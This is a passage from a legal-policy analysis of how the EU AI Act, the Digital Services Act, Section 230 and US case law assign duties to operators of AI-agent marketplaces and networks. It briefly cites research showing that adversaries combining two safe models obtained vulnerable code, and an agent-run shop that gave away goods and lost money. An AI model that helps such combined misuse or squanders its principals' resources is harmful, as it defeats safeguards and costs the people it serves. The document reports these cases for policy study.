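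The case in the last row can still cause harm. Suppose the platform operator forwards only the first 50 applications for each job, to keep costs down. An applicant who reads and approves every message before it goes out, perhaps because of a disability that makes mistakes more likely, will usually apply too late for the employer's agent to see the application. No agent has discriminated against the applicant, and no AI system has ranked anyone. The operator could fix the problem by accepting applications until a deadline and drawing 50 at random, but the AI Act probably doesn't require it to consider this.

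If the same operator used a model to pick the 50 best-qualified applicants, it would owe all the provider duties, even if the model treated applicants more fairly than the queue did. This result is reasonable to defend on the grounds that the Act regulates AI, and that employers were using crude filters under ordinary discrimination law long before agents existed. The defence weakens when agents can fill a queue in seconds, because a rule that did little harm when people were queuing may then determine almost every outcome.

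The hiring rules could also cover marketplaces that have nothing to do with ordinary employment. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an online platform that uses AI to rank self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects the providers' access to work. The guidelines exclude systems that evaluate tender offers, unless the system in practice selects or rejects the self-employed person behind the offer. On a marketplace like OKX's, some agents may be a freelance builder's whole business. If the operator used AI to rank those agents, a regulator would have to decide whether the system was ranking products or the people who built them.

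### When linked agents count as one system

The European Commission's draft treats a combination of modules as a single AI system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. This prevents a provider from escaping the rules by splitting a hiring system into agents whose separate purposes sound harmless, such as one that reads CVs, one that compares them with the job description and one that writes to the chosen applicants. The draft extends the principle to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" and together serve a high-risk purpose. A module remains exempt only if it is truly separable and doesn't feed into the decision.

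This works well when one company supplies all three agents, but it is harder to apply to the hiring marketplace, where the parts come from different companies. The employer's agent and the applicant's agent have different goals, so they may not serve a joint purpose. But the marketplace exists to match people with jobs, and its interaction rules connect the agents for that purpose.

If the combination is one system, somebody must be its provider, and the passage on linked components doesn't settle who. The platform operator is the best candidate when it arranges the agents so that their combined work produces a shortlist, since none of the agents' builders decided how they would fit together. It is a weaker candidate when it only lets independently chosen agents exchange messages, because it would be odd to make every message service the provider of whatever system its users assemble.

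Companies can't yet treat the Commission's reading as settled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The extended consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

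### Becoming a provider through Article 25

A platform operator that is not initially a provider can become one in three ways under Article 25. The article applies to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party", which is broad enough to include a platform operator.

The simplest way for an operator to become a provider is through branding. If the operator of the hiring marketplace buys a high-risk ranking system and puts its own name on it, the operator becomes the provider. The operator and the seller can allocate the provider's obligations differently by contract.

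A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. If the marketplace uses a general-purpose model to summarise messages and then starts using it to recommend applicants, the system becomes high-risk and the marketplace becomes its provider.

The remaining way for the operator to become a provider is to make a substantial modification to a system that is already high-risk. A substantial modification is roughly a change that affects compliance and wasn't foreseen in the original assessment. It is uncertain whether a new interaction rule can count. If the hiring marketplace cuts the time for answering an offer from two days to one minute, recruiters can no longer check what their agents accept. The operator hasn't touched the agents' software, so on a narrow reading it has modified nothing. But if the linked agents count as one system, the time limit is part of that system,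 and changing it could make the operator the system's provider.

The amended Article 25 also determines what help a new provider gets. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor will probably include such a statement, which could leave a platform operator with the provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

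Even a platform operator that is neither provider nor deployer may have a duty under Article 25(4). Companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If an employer's agent relies on the marketplace's identity checks or message service, the marketplace is arguably such a supplier. The agent's provider could then ask for records of how the service treats its agent. But this duty only covers sharing information with individual providers, and doesn't oblige the operator to look for harmful patterns or change a rule.

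Article 25(4) exempts open protocols because it doesn't cover tools, services, processes or components that somebody makes public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. This matches the earlier conclusion that a protocol's author isn't a platform operator.

### What the employer must do as deployer

When the platform operator has no role under the Act, more depends on the deployers. Article 26 lists their duties for high-risk systems, though its paragraph 3 adds none. The table shows how each duty applies to an employer on the hiring marketplace and where the platform operator's choices affect the result.

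| Duty in Article 26 | What the employer does | What the platform operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Follow the instructions for use | Runs the agent as its builder directs | Whether the marketplace's rules make this possible |
| (2) Assign human oversight | Gives trained recruiters the authority to step in | How long offers stay open for a person to check |
| (4) Use relevant and representative input data | Writes suitable job criteria | Which applications reach the agent |
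| (5) Monitor, report risks and incidents, and suspend use if needed | Watches and stops its own agent | Whether anyone can stop the other agents |
| (6) Keep logs for at least six months | Keeps the logs under its control | The record of dealings between agents |
| (7) Inform workers and their representatives | Tells staff before using the agent at work | Nothing |
| (8) Register, if a public authority | Doesn't use an agent missing from the EU database | Nothing |
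| (9) Assess data protection risks, where the law requires it | Uses information from the agent's builder | What the marketplace does with applicants' data |
| (10) Obtain authorisation for certain biometric searches | Nothing, since the rule covers criminal suspects | Nothing |
| (11) Tell people that AI helps to decide about them | Informs applicants | Whether the notice reaches a person or only an agent |
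| (12) Cooperate with authorities | Explains its use of the agent | Whether investigators can see other agents' actions |

The Act limits two of these duties to what the deployer controls. An employer must ensure that input data is representative only "to the extent" that it controls the data, and must keep only the logs under its control. These limits are fair, because an employer can't answer for applications it never received. But when the marketplace forwards the first 50 applications and discards the rest, it controls which applications the employer receives and has no duty to ensure that they are representative.

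The duty to suspend use has a similar weakness. If employers' agents begin to copy each other's low offers, one employer can withdraw its agent, but the others continue. Only the platform operator could pause all the negotiations at once.

Article 27 also requires some deployers, but not most private employers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. A hospital that hires nurses through the marketplace might therefore have to carry one out, while a software company wouldn't.

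The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the risks occur. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If a public employment service ran the hiring marketplace and used a vendor's model to match jobseekers with vacancies, it would be a deployer and would have to assess the matching. This is one of the few cases where the Act would require a platform operator to examine in advance how its platform affects people.

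### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 affects more platforms because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and the use of AI that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

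On an agent platform, the provider often can't know whether its agent is dealing with a person. An employer's agent, for example, may be negotiating with a human applicant or with another agent. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a 2026 policy brief by Nugteren from the Mila research institute, explains how the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address this case. Under the draft, an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a person, and interaction includes exchanges of actions as well as words. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published the final guidelines on 20 July 2026.

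The platform operator could make disclosure easy by giving every account a field that identifies it as a person or an agent, but Article 50 puts the duty to disclose on the agent's provider. Nugteren notes that the draft doesn't cover outputs shaped by several agents. An applicant might learn that an AI rejected the application without learning that three companies' agents contributed to the decision. Nugteren would require providers to disclose this too, but the platform operator is often the only party that knows how many agents took part.

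### The duty to analyse interactions

Article 72(2) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This monitoring must include, "where relevant", an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. Recital 155 adds other devices and software, so the analysis could extend to a marketplace's ordinary code, including its application queue.

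In the hiring marketplace, the builder of an employer's agent would have to check whether the agent behaves differently when it deals with other agents. The builder might find, for example, that the agent offers less to applicants whose agents accept quickly, and could fix this by retraining the agent or changing its instructions.

The builder would find it harder to detect a pattern that involves several companies. Suppose agents from five builders all treat the last agreed salary as a ceiling for the next offer, and pay drifts downwards. Each builder sees only its own agent making sensible offers. The article allows providers to use data from deployers and other sources, but it doesn't require the platform operator to supply any. Nugteren makes the same criticism more generally, noting that each provider analyses its own encounters and that there is no mechanism for combining the findings.

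The Act divides incident reporting in a similar way. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. If five agents contribute to a harm, five providers may each send a partial report, and the platform operator may send none.

Combining the reports might not be enough to identify the cause. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an advanced AI system examined records of tasks that teams of agents had failed. It identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. Newer models would probably do better, but they would also need a complete record, and on many platforms only the operator can provide one.

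The Commission could improve this without new legislation. It has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply. It could use the template to ask providers to list the platforms where their agents operate, the records each platform supplies and the interactions the providers can't observe. Providers would then have a reason to demand better records from platform operators, or to avoid platforms whose operators refuse. The template still wouldn't give the Commission power over an operator that is not a provider.

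### The company workflow and the open network

The Act fits a company workflow better, because one firm controls the agents and their rules. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", according to the definition quoted by Austria's regulator, RTR. An insurer that builds its own team of agents can therefore be both provider and deployer without selling anything. If it buys a finished claims product and uses it as instructed, it is only a deployer.

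Most of the Act's duties then depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a workflow that settles car insurance claims falls outside it. The Act's high-risk duties therefore don't protect policyholders whose valid claims the agents reject. If the insurer adapts the same software to set health insurance premiums, the system becomes high-risk and the insurer becomes its provider under Article 25. The insurer must then manage the risks of the whole workflow, including its shared memory and approval steps.

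An orchestration system can also become high-risk if it assigns work to people, because Annex III includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A manager agent that sends difficult insurance claims to whichever employee has made the fewest mistakes could qualify, even if the claims are outside the high-risk rules. The employer would then owe duties to its staff, including telling them about the system, but the rule wouldn't protect policyholders.

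On an open network such as Moltbook, there may be no deployer, because someone who sends an agent there for fun is engaged in a personal activity, and the operator doesn't need an AI system to store posts and count votes. If the operator uses AI to recommend posts, it may be a provider or deployer of the recommender, but recommending posts is not normally a high-risk use. The companies that provide the agents still have transparency duties if people read or answer the posts.

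None of this would have required Moltbook's operator to fix the exposed database described earlier. The high-risk duties apply to particular AI systems and their intended uses, but the fault was in the website where the agents interacted. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, is a more likely source of duties for such a site. The Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for defective products, may matter after harm has occurred.

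### Should the Act change?

In explaining how the Act covers agents, the European Commission says the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient. It sees no immediate need for a separate legal category, though it calls its regulatory considerations preliminary. This is largely right about agents, but it doesn't help with a platform operator whose rules contain no AI.

Hacker and Holweg would also treat agents as AI systems, but with distinct obligations. An alternative would be a new legal category for general-purpose agents. Rules based on a fixed intended purpose fit these agents badly, because the same agent might plan a holiday and screen job applicants. The new category could instead base duties on what an agent is able to do.

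But the term "AI agent" has no settled meaning, and companies would have an incentive to argue that their products fell just outside it. The draft guidelines already count high-risk uses as part of the purpose of many broadly marketed systems. For interaction harm, a new category would also regulate the wrong party, because it would add duties for the builder of a general-purpose agent but none for the operator whose queue shut out slower applicants.

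Hacker and Holweg propose changes to contract law that more closely resemble the platform's rules. They suggest a "traffic light" system, in which the permission an agent needs depends on the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. In the hiring marketplace, an agent might be free to arrange an interview but need a person's approval before accepting a job. The platform operator could enforce this for every agent by refusing to record an acceptance without approval.

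Another proposal is to make agents high-risk once they reach a certain level of autonomy, whatever they are for. Nugteren thinks the Commission should consider this when it reviews Annex III, but would also look at whether an agent can start tasks by itself and which tools it can use. An agent that can only query a search engine is very different from one with access to a bank account. An autonomy threshold would bring more marketplace participants under the Act. It would also impose full high-risk duties on many builders whose agents cause no harm on their own, even though the harms it is meant to address often depend on the platform.

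Nugteren's main concern is harm between agents that different organisations control. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, provides one piece of evidence. In its experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for each model separately. This is good evidence that testing models one at a time can miss a danger. But the paper studies deliberate misuse, so it is weak evidence that honest agents will harm each other by accident. Experiments described earlier, such as those on shared budgets, are better evidence of accidental harm.

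The brief makes nine recommendations, including tests of how agents interact, verifiable agent identities, shared incident investigations and a way for outsiders to report problems. Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each party can see. Model developers would document known interaction problems, while system providers and deployers would have the main duty to test agents in the settings where they work. On a marketplace, this sensible principle supports giving responsibility to the platform operator, which usually sees more of the interactions than any provider or deployer, but the brief doesn't single out operators.

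Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt have a deeper objection to the Act's design, which they think assumes that a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable after release and that each party has a distinct role. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company gave it better models and tools and added a second agent as "CEO". At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two sites are too few to show how often this happens, but the case illustrates why an assessment before release can't predict what an agent will do with different people and conditions.

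They also doubt that authorities could enforce the Act well against agents, because national bodies and the AI Office share the work and lack technical expertise. Regulating platform operators would give these authorities more companies to supervise. It could also make supervision easier, since one marketplace may hold records for thousands of agents whose builders are in many countries.

The Commission could address part of the problem in the separate guidelines it is preparing on Article 25. It could state that a platform operator that arranges other companies' agents to serve a high-risk purpose is the provider of the combined system, and explain when a new interaction rule counts as a substantial modification. This would cover a hiring marketplace that uses several agents to produce its shortlists, but not the simple queue that forwards the first 50 applications, unless the Commission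 stretched the definition of an AI system to include ordinary software. To cover that queue, lawmakers would have to create a duty for whoever controls the interaction rules, whether or not the rules use AI.

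## The platform operator as an online intermediary

A platform operator that uses no AI may have no obligations under the AI Act, but it still runs an online service, and the EU and the United States have had special rules for such services for decades. Many of those rules protect the service, including intermediary exemptions from liability for what users do or post. The operator of an agent marketplace or an open network could try to claim such an exemption. The exemption covers wrongs committed by others, so whether it applies would depend largely on whether a court blames a harm on the agents or on the platform rules they were following.

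### Why the law shields platforms

A newspaper's editors read what they print, so it seems fair to hold the publisher liable for libel. But a website with millions of users can't check every post before it appears. If it were liable for every post, it would have reason to delete anything risky, including much that is lawful, just as the fully liable marketplace in the earlier example would block honest trades.

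In 1995, a New York court ruled against Prodigy, an online service that moderated its message boards. The decision was one of the 1990s rulings that discouraged services from screening posts. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act the next year, partly so that services could moderate without becoming liable as publishers.

These reasons are weaker for agent platforms. AI models can read messages in bulk, and many useful interaction rules, such as a cap on payments, don't require anyone to judge a message. But an operator that were held responsible for the truth of every agent's sales pitch would face the same problem as the early websites.

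### The EU's hosting exemption

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Under Article 6, a hosting service, which stores information for its users, isn't liable for illegal information it doesn't know about, provided it removes the information promptly once it finds out. Article 8 bars governments from requiring a service to monitor everything it stores. Under Article 7, a service that voluntarily looks for illegal material in good faith keeps its exemption, so the DSA doesn't discourage moderation the way the Prodigy ruling did.

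The Court of Justice of the European Union limits the exemption to services that stay neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a case about counterfeits and other infringing goods on eBay, the Court held that eBay would lose the exemption if it played an "active role" that gave it knowledge of the offers or control over them. Promoting particular offers, or helping sellers present them better, would count as an active role. Storing offers, setting the terms of service and charging for the service would not.

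This helps safety because most interaction rules resemble terms of service, so an operator should be able to check identities or limit spending without losing the exemption. It also means that a company can be the platform operator under the four-power test without being liable for what its users sell.

Ordinary ranking probably doesn't end the exemption either. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court held that automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations based on users' preferences did not show that the company knew about specific illegal videos. A service does lose the exemption when a user acts under its authority or control. In consumer law, a marketplace also loses it when it leads an average consumer to believe that it is the seller.

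The Court narrowed the protection further on 2 December 2025 in *Russmedia*. On a Romanian classifieds site, someone had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator was jointly responsible for the personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that the hosting exemption does not protect operators from GDPR duties. Operators of such sites must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication. They must check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if neither is true.

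The site's own choices mattered to this result. It let people advertise anonymously, it decided how to present advertisements, and its terms reserved the right to copy, change and pass on their content. An agent platform could easily make similar choices. Suppose an applicant's agent on the hiring marketplace mentions an illness to explain a gap in a CV, and the explanation is part of a profile the operator will publish. After *Russmedia*, the operator may have to identify that detail before publication. The ruling applies less clearly to a private message between two agents, because the Court was dealing with public advertisements.

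### Trader checks and systemic risks

The DSA also imposes duties before any harm occurs. Under Article 30, before a trader can sell on a marketplace where consumers buy from businesses, the operator must collect the trader's name, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade registration number, and make its best efforts to check them. The operator must also make reasonable efforts to check listings at random against official databases of illegal products.

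Checks like these would help victims of the anonymous builder who has only a cryptocurrency wallet, because they would at least know whom to sue. But Article 30 protects consumers, so it doesn't apply when one company's agent buys from another's. It also exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, which could include a marketplace that three people run with good software.

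Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must assess the systemic risks of their service at least once a year and reduce them, or face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The assessment covers the service's design, including its recommendation systems and terms, and how people might exploit it with automated tools. This is probably the closest EU law comes to imposing a safety duty on those who write interaction rules, since the duty applies even if no user has done anything wrong.

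Few agent platforms are likely to reach the threshold. The DSA counts people and companies as users, and it lets operators exclude bots they can identify. A site with 100 million agents and 50,000 owners would fall far below the threshold. The DSA's listed risks also fit agents imperfectly. They include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health, but no general category covers financial losses from a chain of automated trades.

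### Section 230 and claims about design

Section 230 bars US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection is broader than the EU's, because courts have applied it even when a service knew about an unlawful post and left it up. Plaintiffs usually try to get around it by arguing that the service helped create the harmful content, or that their claim isn't about publishing.

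Roommates.com, a site for people looking for shared housing, lost part of its protection because it had helped to create content. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the site was responsible for the questions and the matching, but not for what users wrote in an open comments box. (The site eventually won because the court decided that the housing discrimination laws didn't cover the choice of a roommate.) A message form on an agent platform could raise the same issue. If the hiring marketplace made applicants' agents fill in a field for age and filtered applications by the answers, its operator would struggle to argue that only the agents were responsible.

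*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. Parents sued Snap after their sons died in a high-speed crash. One of the car's occupants had opened the filter shortly before. The appeals court let the claim proceed because it rested on Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

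*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. A ten-year-old girl died attempting a choking "challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended to her. Another federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), for example, a different appeals court treated Facebook's ranking of posts as part of publishing them.

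*Lemmon* is the more useful precedent for interaction harm. A shared allowance without quotas, or a checkout that lets agents order before they read their messages, can cause harm even if every message is lawful and true. A claim over such a rule wouldn't require the operator to edit any messages. *Anderson* is more relevant to how a marketplace ranks its agents, where the law is much less certain.

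### The social media trials of 2026

Lawsuits over addictive design are testing these arguments on a large scale. In March 2026, in the first case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026). Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

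Operators of agent platforms could make an argument much like Meta's. If two agents bid each other up to a ruinous price, the marketplace's operator could argue that the agents' bids caused the loss. The agents' owners would reply that the marketplace had no cap on bids. The appeal could therefore affect platform operators even though it doesn't involve AI agents.

Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending, but the plaintiffs in the next cases chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, as Claims Journal reports. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta also settled with the last plaintiff suing it just after the second Los Angeles trial began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that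 Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2. These settlements show that design claims can be very expensive for a platform, but they create no precedent.

In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made the claims harder to stop early. It let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without deciding how Section 230 applies to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). It held that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) argues that this will hurt small services as well as big ones. The ruling's critics at Techdirt, in *section 230*, think the law's main value was always that it ended weak cases as early as possible. They have a point about small agent platforms, which might go bankrupt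 during a lawsuit they would eventually have won.

Causation can defeat a design claim even where Section 230 doesn't. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that New York's highest court voted 4–3 in November to dismiss lawsuits over the racist attack. Survivors and relatives had accused social media companies of helping to radicalise the gunman. The majority held that, for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the shooter's actions were not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed and run their platforms. The dissenters thought the families had shown enough for their cases to continue.

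This obstacle should be lower for many claims against platform operators. A missing spending limit leads to a financial loss much more directly than a recommendation system leads to a massacre. The obstacle could still be high when a loss passes through a long chain of agents with different owners.

### When a marketplace counts as the seller

A separate line of cases concerns defective goods that other companies sold on Amazon's marketplace. Section 230 has been little help to Amazon against claims based on the sale itself, because selling a product isn't publishing information. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon counts as a seller, which in most states would make it liable even if it had been careful.

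| Case | What happened | Result for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (Pennsylvania law, 2019) | A dog collar broke and the leash blinded a woman in one eye; nobody could find the seller | A federal court ruled that Amazon was a seller, then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, which settled |
| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | A laptop battery that Amazon had stored and shipped exploded | Amazon could be strictly liable |
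| *Loomis* (California, 2021) | A hoverboard that the seller had shipped itself caught fire | Amazon could be strictly liable |
| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and shipped | Amazon was not a seller, because it had never held title to the product |

The California courts looked at how much of the transaction Amazon controlled. Amazon took the payment, stood between buyer and seller, and could press sellers to make their goods safer. An agent marketplace that holds customers' money in escrow and decides which agents may trade has similar control. In Texas, the same marketplace would probably not be liable, because it never owns what its agents sell. The comparison is limited because these cases involved physical goods, and it is unclear whether an agent's research report or negotiation is a product. The EU's new Product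 Liability Directive has its own rule on when online platforms are liable for defective products.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) used a regulatory duty to hold Amazon responsible for unsafe products. In July 2024, it ruled that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods that it stored and shipped for other sellers. The case covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and hairdryers without protection against electric shock. Amazon argued that it was exempt as a logistics provider, but the exemption is for companies that *solely* receive, hold or transport goods, and the CPSC found that Amazon did far more. In January 2025, the CPSC ordered Amazon to warn buyers and offer refunds, and Amazon challenged the order in court that March.

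The CPSC's approach would work well for agent platforms. An operator that admits the agents, holds the money and settles the disputes shouldn't escape a safety duty by calling itself neutral software. The ruling also separates the duty to warn from the duty to compensate, which are easy to confuse. Amazon can have to warn buyers about a dangerous detector even in a state where it wouldn't have to compensate someone the detector failed to protect.

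Tax authorities have gone further, with less resistance. In 2018, the US Supreme Court let states tax sales by out-of-state online retailers, and every state with a general sales tax now requires large marketplaces to collect it for their sellers. Since July 2021, the EU has treated marketplaces as the seller for VAT purposes in many sales by traders from outside the EU. One marketplace is much easier to supervise than 100,000 sellers, and it already handles the payments. The same reasoning supports giving agent platforms simple duties tied to payments, such as keeping transaction records. Tax collection is a poor precedent for liability, however, because a marketplace can calculate the tax on a sale in advance, whereas somebody has to prove who caused a loss.

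### Is an agent's act "content", and who is the user?

Neither exemption treats the agent as the user. The DSA's users are natural or legal persons, and Section 230 refers to information from another "person or entity". The obvious candidate for the user is whoever sent the agent to the platform. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that a shopping agent was a tool and that its user was the one who entered Amazon's site. That case concerned an anti-hacking law, so it doesn't bind courts interpreting Section 230, but they would probably find the reasoning attractive.

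Moltbook is the platform that most easily fits the category of online intermediary. If an agent there posts a libel, the operator is storing information for the agent's owner. In the EU, the operator would be exempt from liability until it learned of the post, and in the United States it would probably be protected even afterwards. If the owner objects that the agent wrote the post unprompted, that dispute is between the owner and the victim. The exposed database is different because it was a failure of the site's own security, not something a user had posted.

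Neither exemption helps an insurer in its claims workflow, because the insurer owns all the agents and no outside user is involved. The same is true of a marketplace's own agents. If a retailer's own shopping agent makes a false claim about a product, the retailer has no independent user to blame.

The exemptions can cover listings and messages because these are information, but a payment is harder to describe as content. US law already allows duties on transactions. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit held that Santa Monica could forbid home-rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes, because the rule did not require the sites to monitor or remove listings. For the same reason, a city or state could probably forbid an agent marketplace from processing payments above an owner's limit.

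The table shows how both exemptions might apply to things an operator could do. Courts have decided few, if any, cases about agents, so its entries are predictions.

| What the platform operator does | EU hosting exemption | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a builder's false description of an agent | Applies until the operator knows | Applies even after the operator knows |
| Ranks agents automatically by relevance | Probably still applies | Courts disagree |
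| Writes or promotes one builder's listing | Probably lost for that listing | Lost for what the operator writes; uncertain for promotion |
| Supplies an agent that makes false claims | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| Forwards only the first 50 job applications | Probably doesn't apply | Uncertain |
| Lets agents spend without any limit | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

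US law is unclear on whether running the job queue counts as publishing, because publishers also choose what to pass on. An operator could argue that it was only deciding which applications to publish to employers. An excluded applicant would answer that the operator was rationing access without looking at the applications. *Lemmon* favours the applicant, while *M.P. v. Meta* gives the operator some support.

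Matching is the hardest case under the "active role" test. A search tool that returns the three best agents for a task resembles the automatic recommendations that the Court of Justice accepted for YouTube. An operator that selects one agent, sets its price and assigns it the job has much more knowledge and control, even if software makes every decision. The law would then treat a hands-off operator more leniently than one that matches agents carefully, although the experiments on search results suggest that careful matching can greatly benefit customers. The DSA protects good-faith searches for illegal content, but it has no similar protection for an operator that matches agents closely to make trade safer.

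### Shutting out rivals' agents

Whoever is responsible for safety needs the power to exclude dangerous agents, and can use the same power against competitors. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, shows how difficult it can be to separate the two uses.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can shop on a user's behalf. The browser runs on the user's computer. The agent takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives its next instructions. Amazon, which launched its own agents in 2025, told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Comet's agent was not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the agent's visits with text that would have let Amazon's site detect an active agent and block it.

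Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. She reasoned that a shopper's permission was not enough when Amazon had refused permission. At the time, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit warned that giving platforms this veto could restrict consumers' choices while protecting the platforms' advertising revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

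The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission, and Smith reasoned that, on the evidence so far, it was the shopper who accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, since Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

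Amazon's safety arguments did not persuade the court either. Amazon warned that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but it was unclear that customers would blame Amazon for an agent they had chosen to use. Its expert also described security risks, but only one involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon's, and Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks. Comet may still have been unsafe, but this suggests that somebody independent should look at the evidence when an operator excludes a rival on safety grounds.

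The ruling is narrow. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, such as tort law. He also left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. He noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports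 that Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. So platform operators in the western states can still exclude agents, but they will find it harder to use hacking law against an agent that looks like an ordinary browser.

An operator can't enforce rules against agents it doesn't recognise, so it can't fairly be held responsible for them. Requiring agents to identify themselves would solve that problem but also make it easy for Amazon to turn away every agent that competes with its own.

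The EU restrains this kind of exclusion mainly through the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to "gatekeepers", a term it uses more narrowly than Kraakman does. A company generally qualifies if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Amazon qualifies through its marketplace, so it may not favour its own products in rankings there, and it must give users, and anyone they authorise, continuous access to the data they generate there.

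An agent could use that right to read a shopper's order history. But the DMA gives it no explicit right to place an order, and a new agent marketplace is unlikely to be big enough for the DMA to apply. Competition law may cover some of what the DMA leaves out. According to a headline from PYMNTS, Meta had to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp during an EU antitrust investigation.

### Certified delegation

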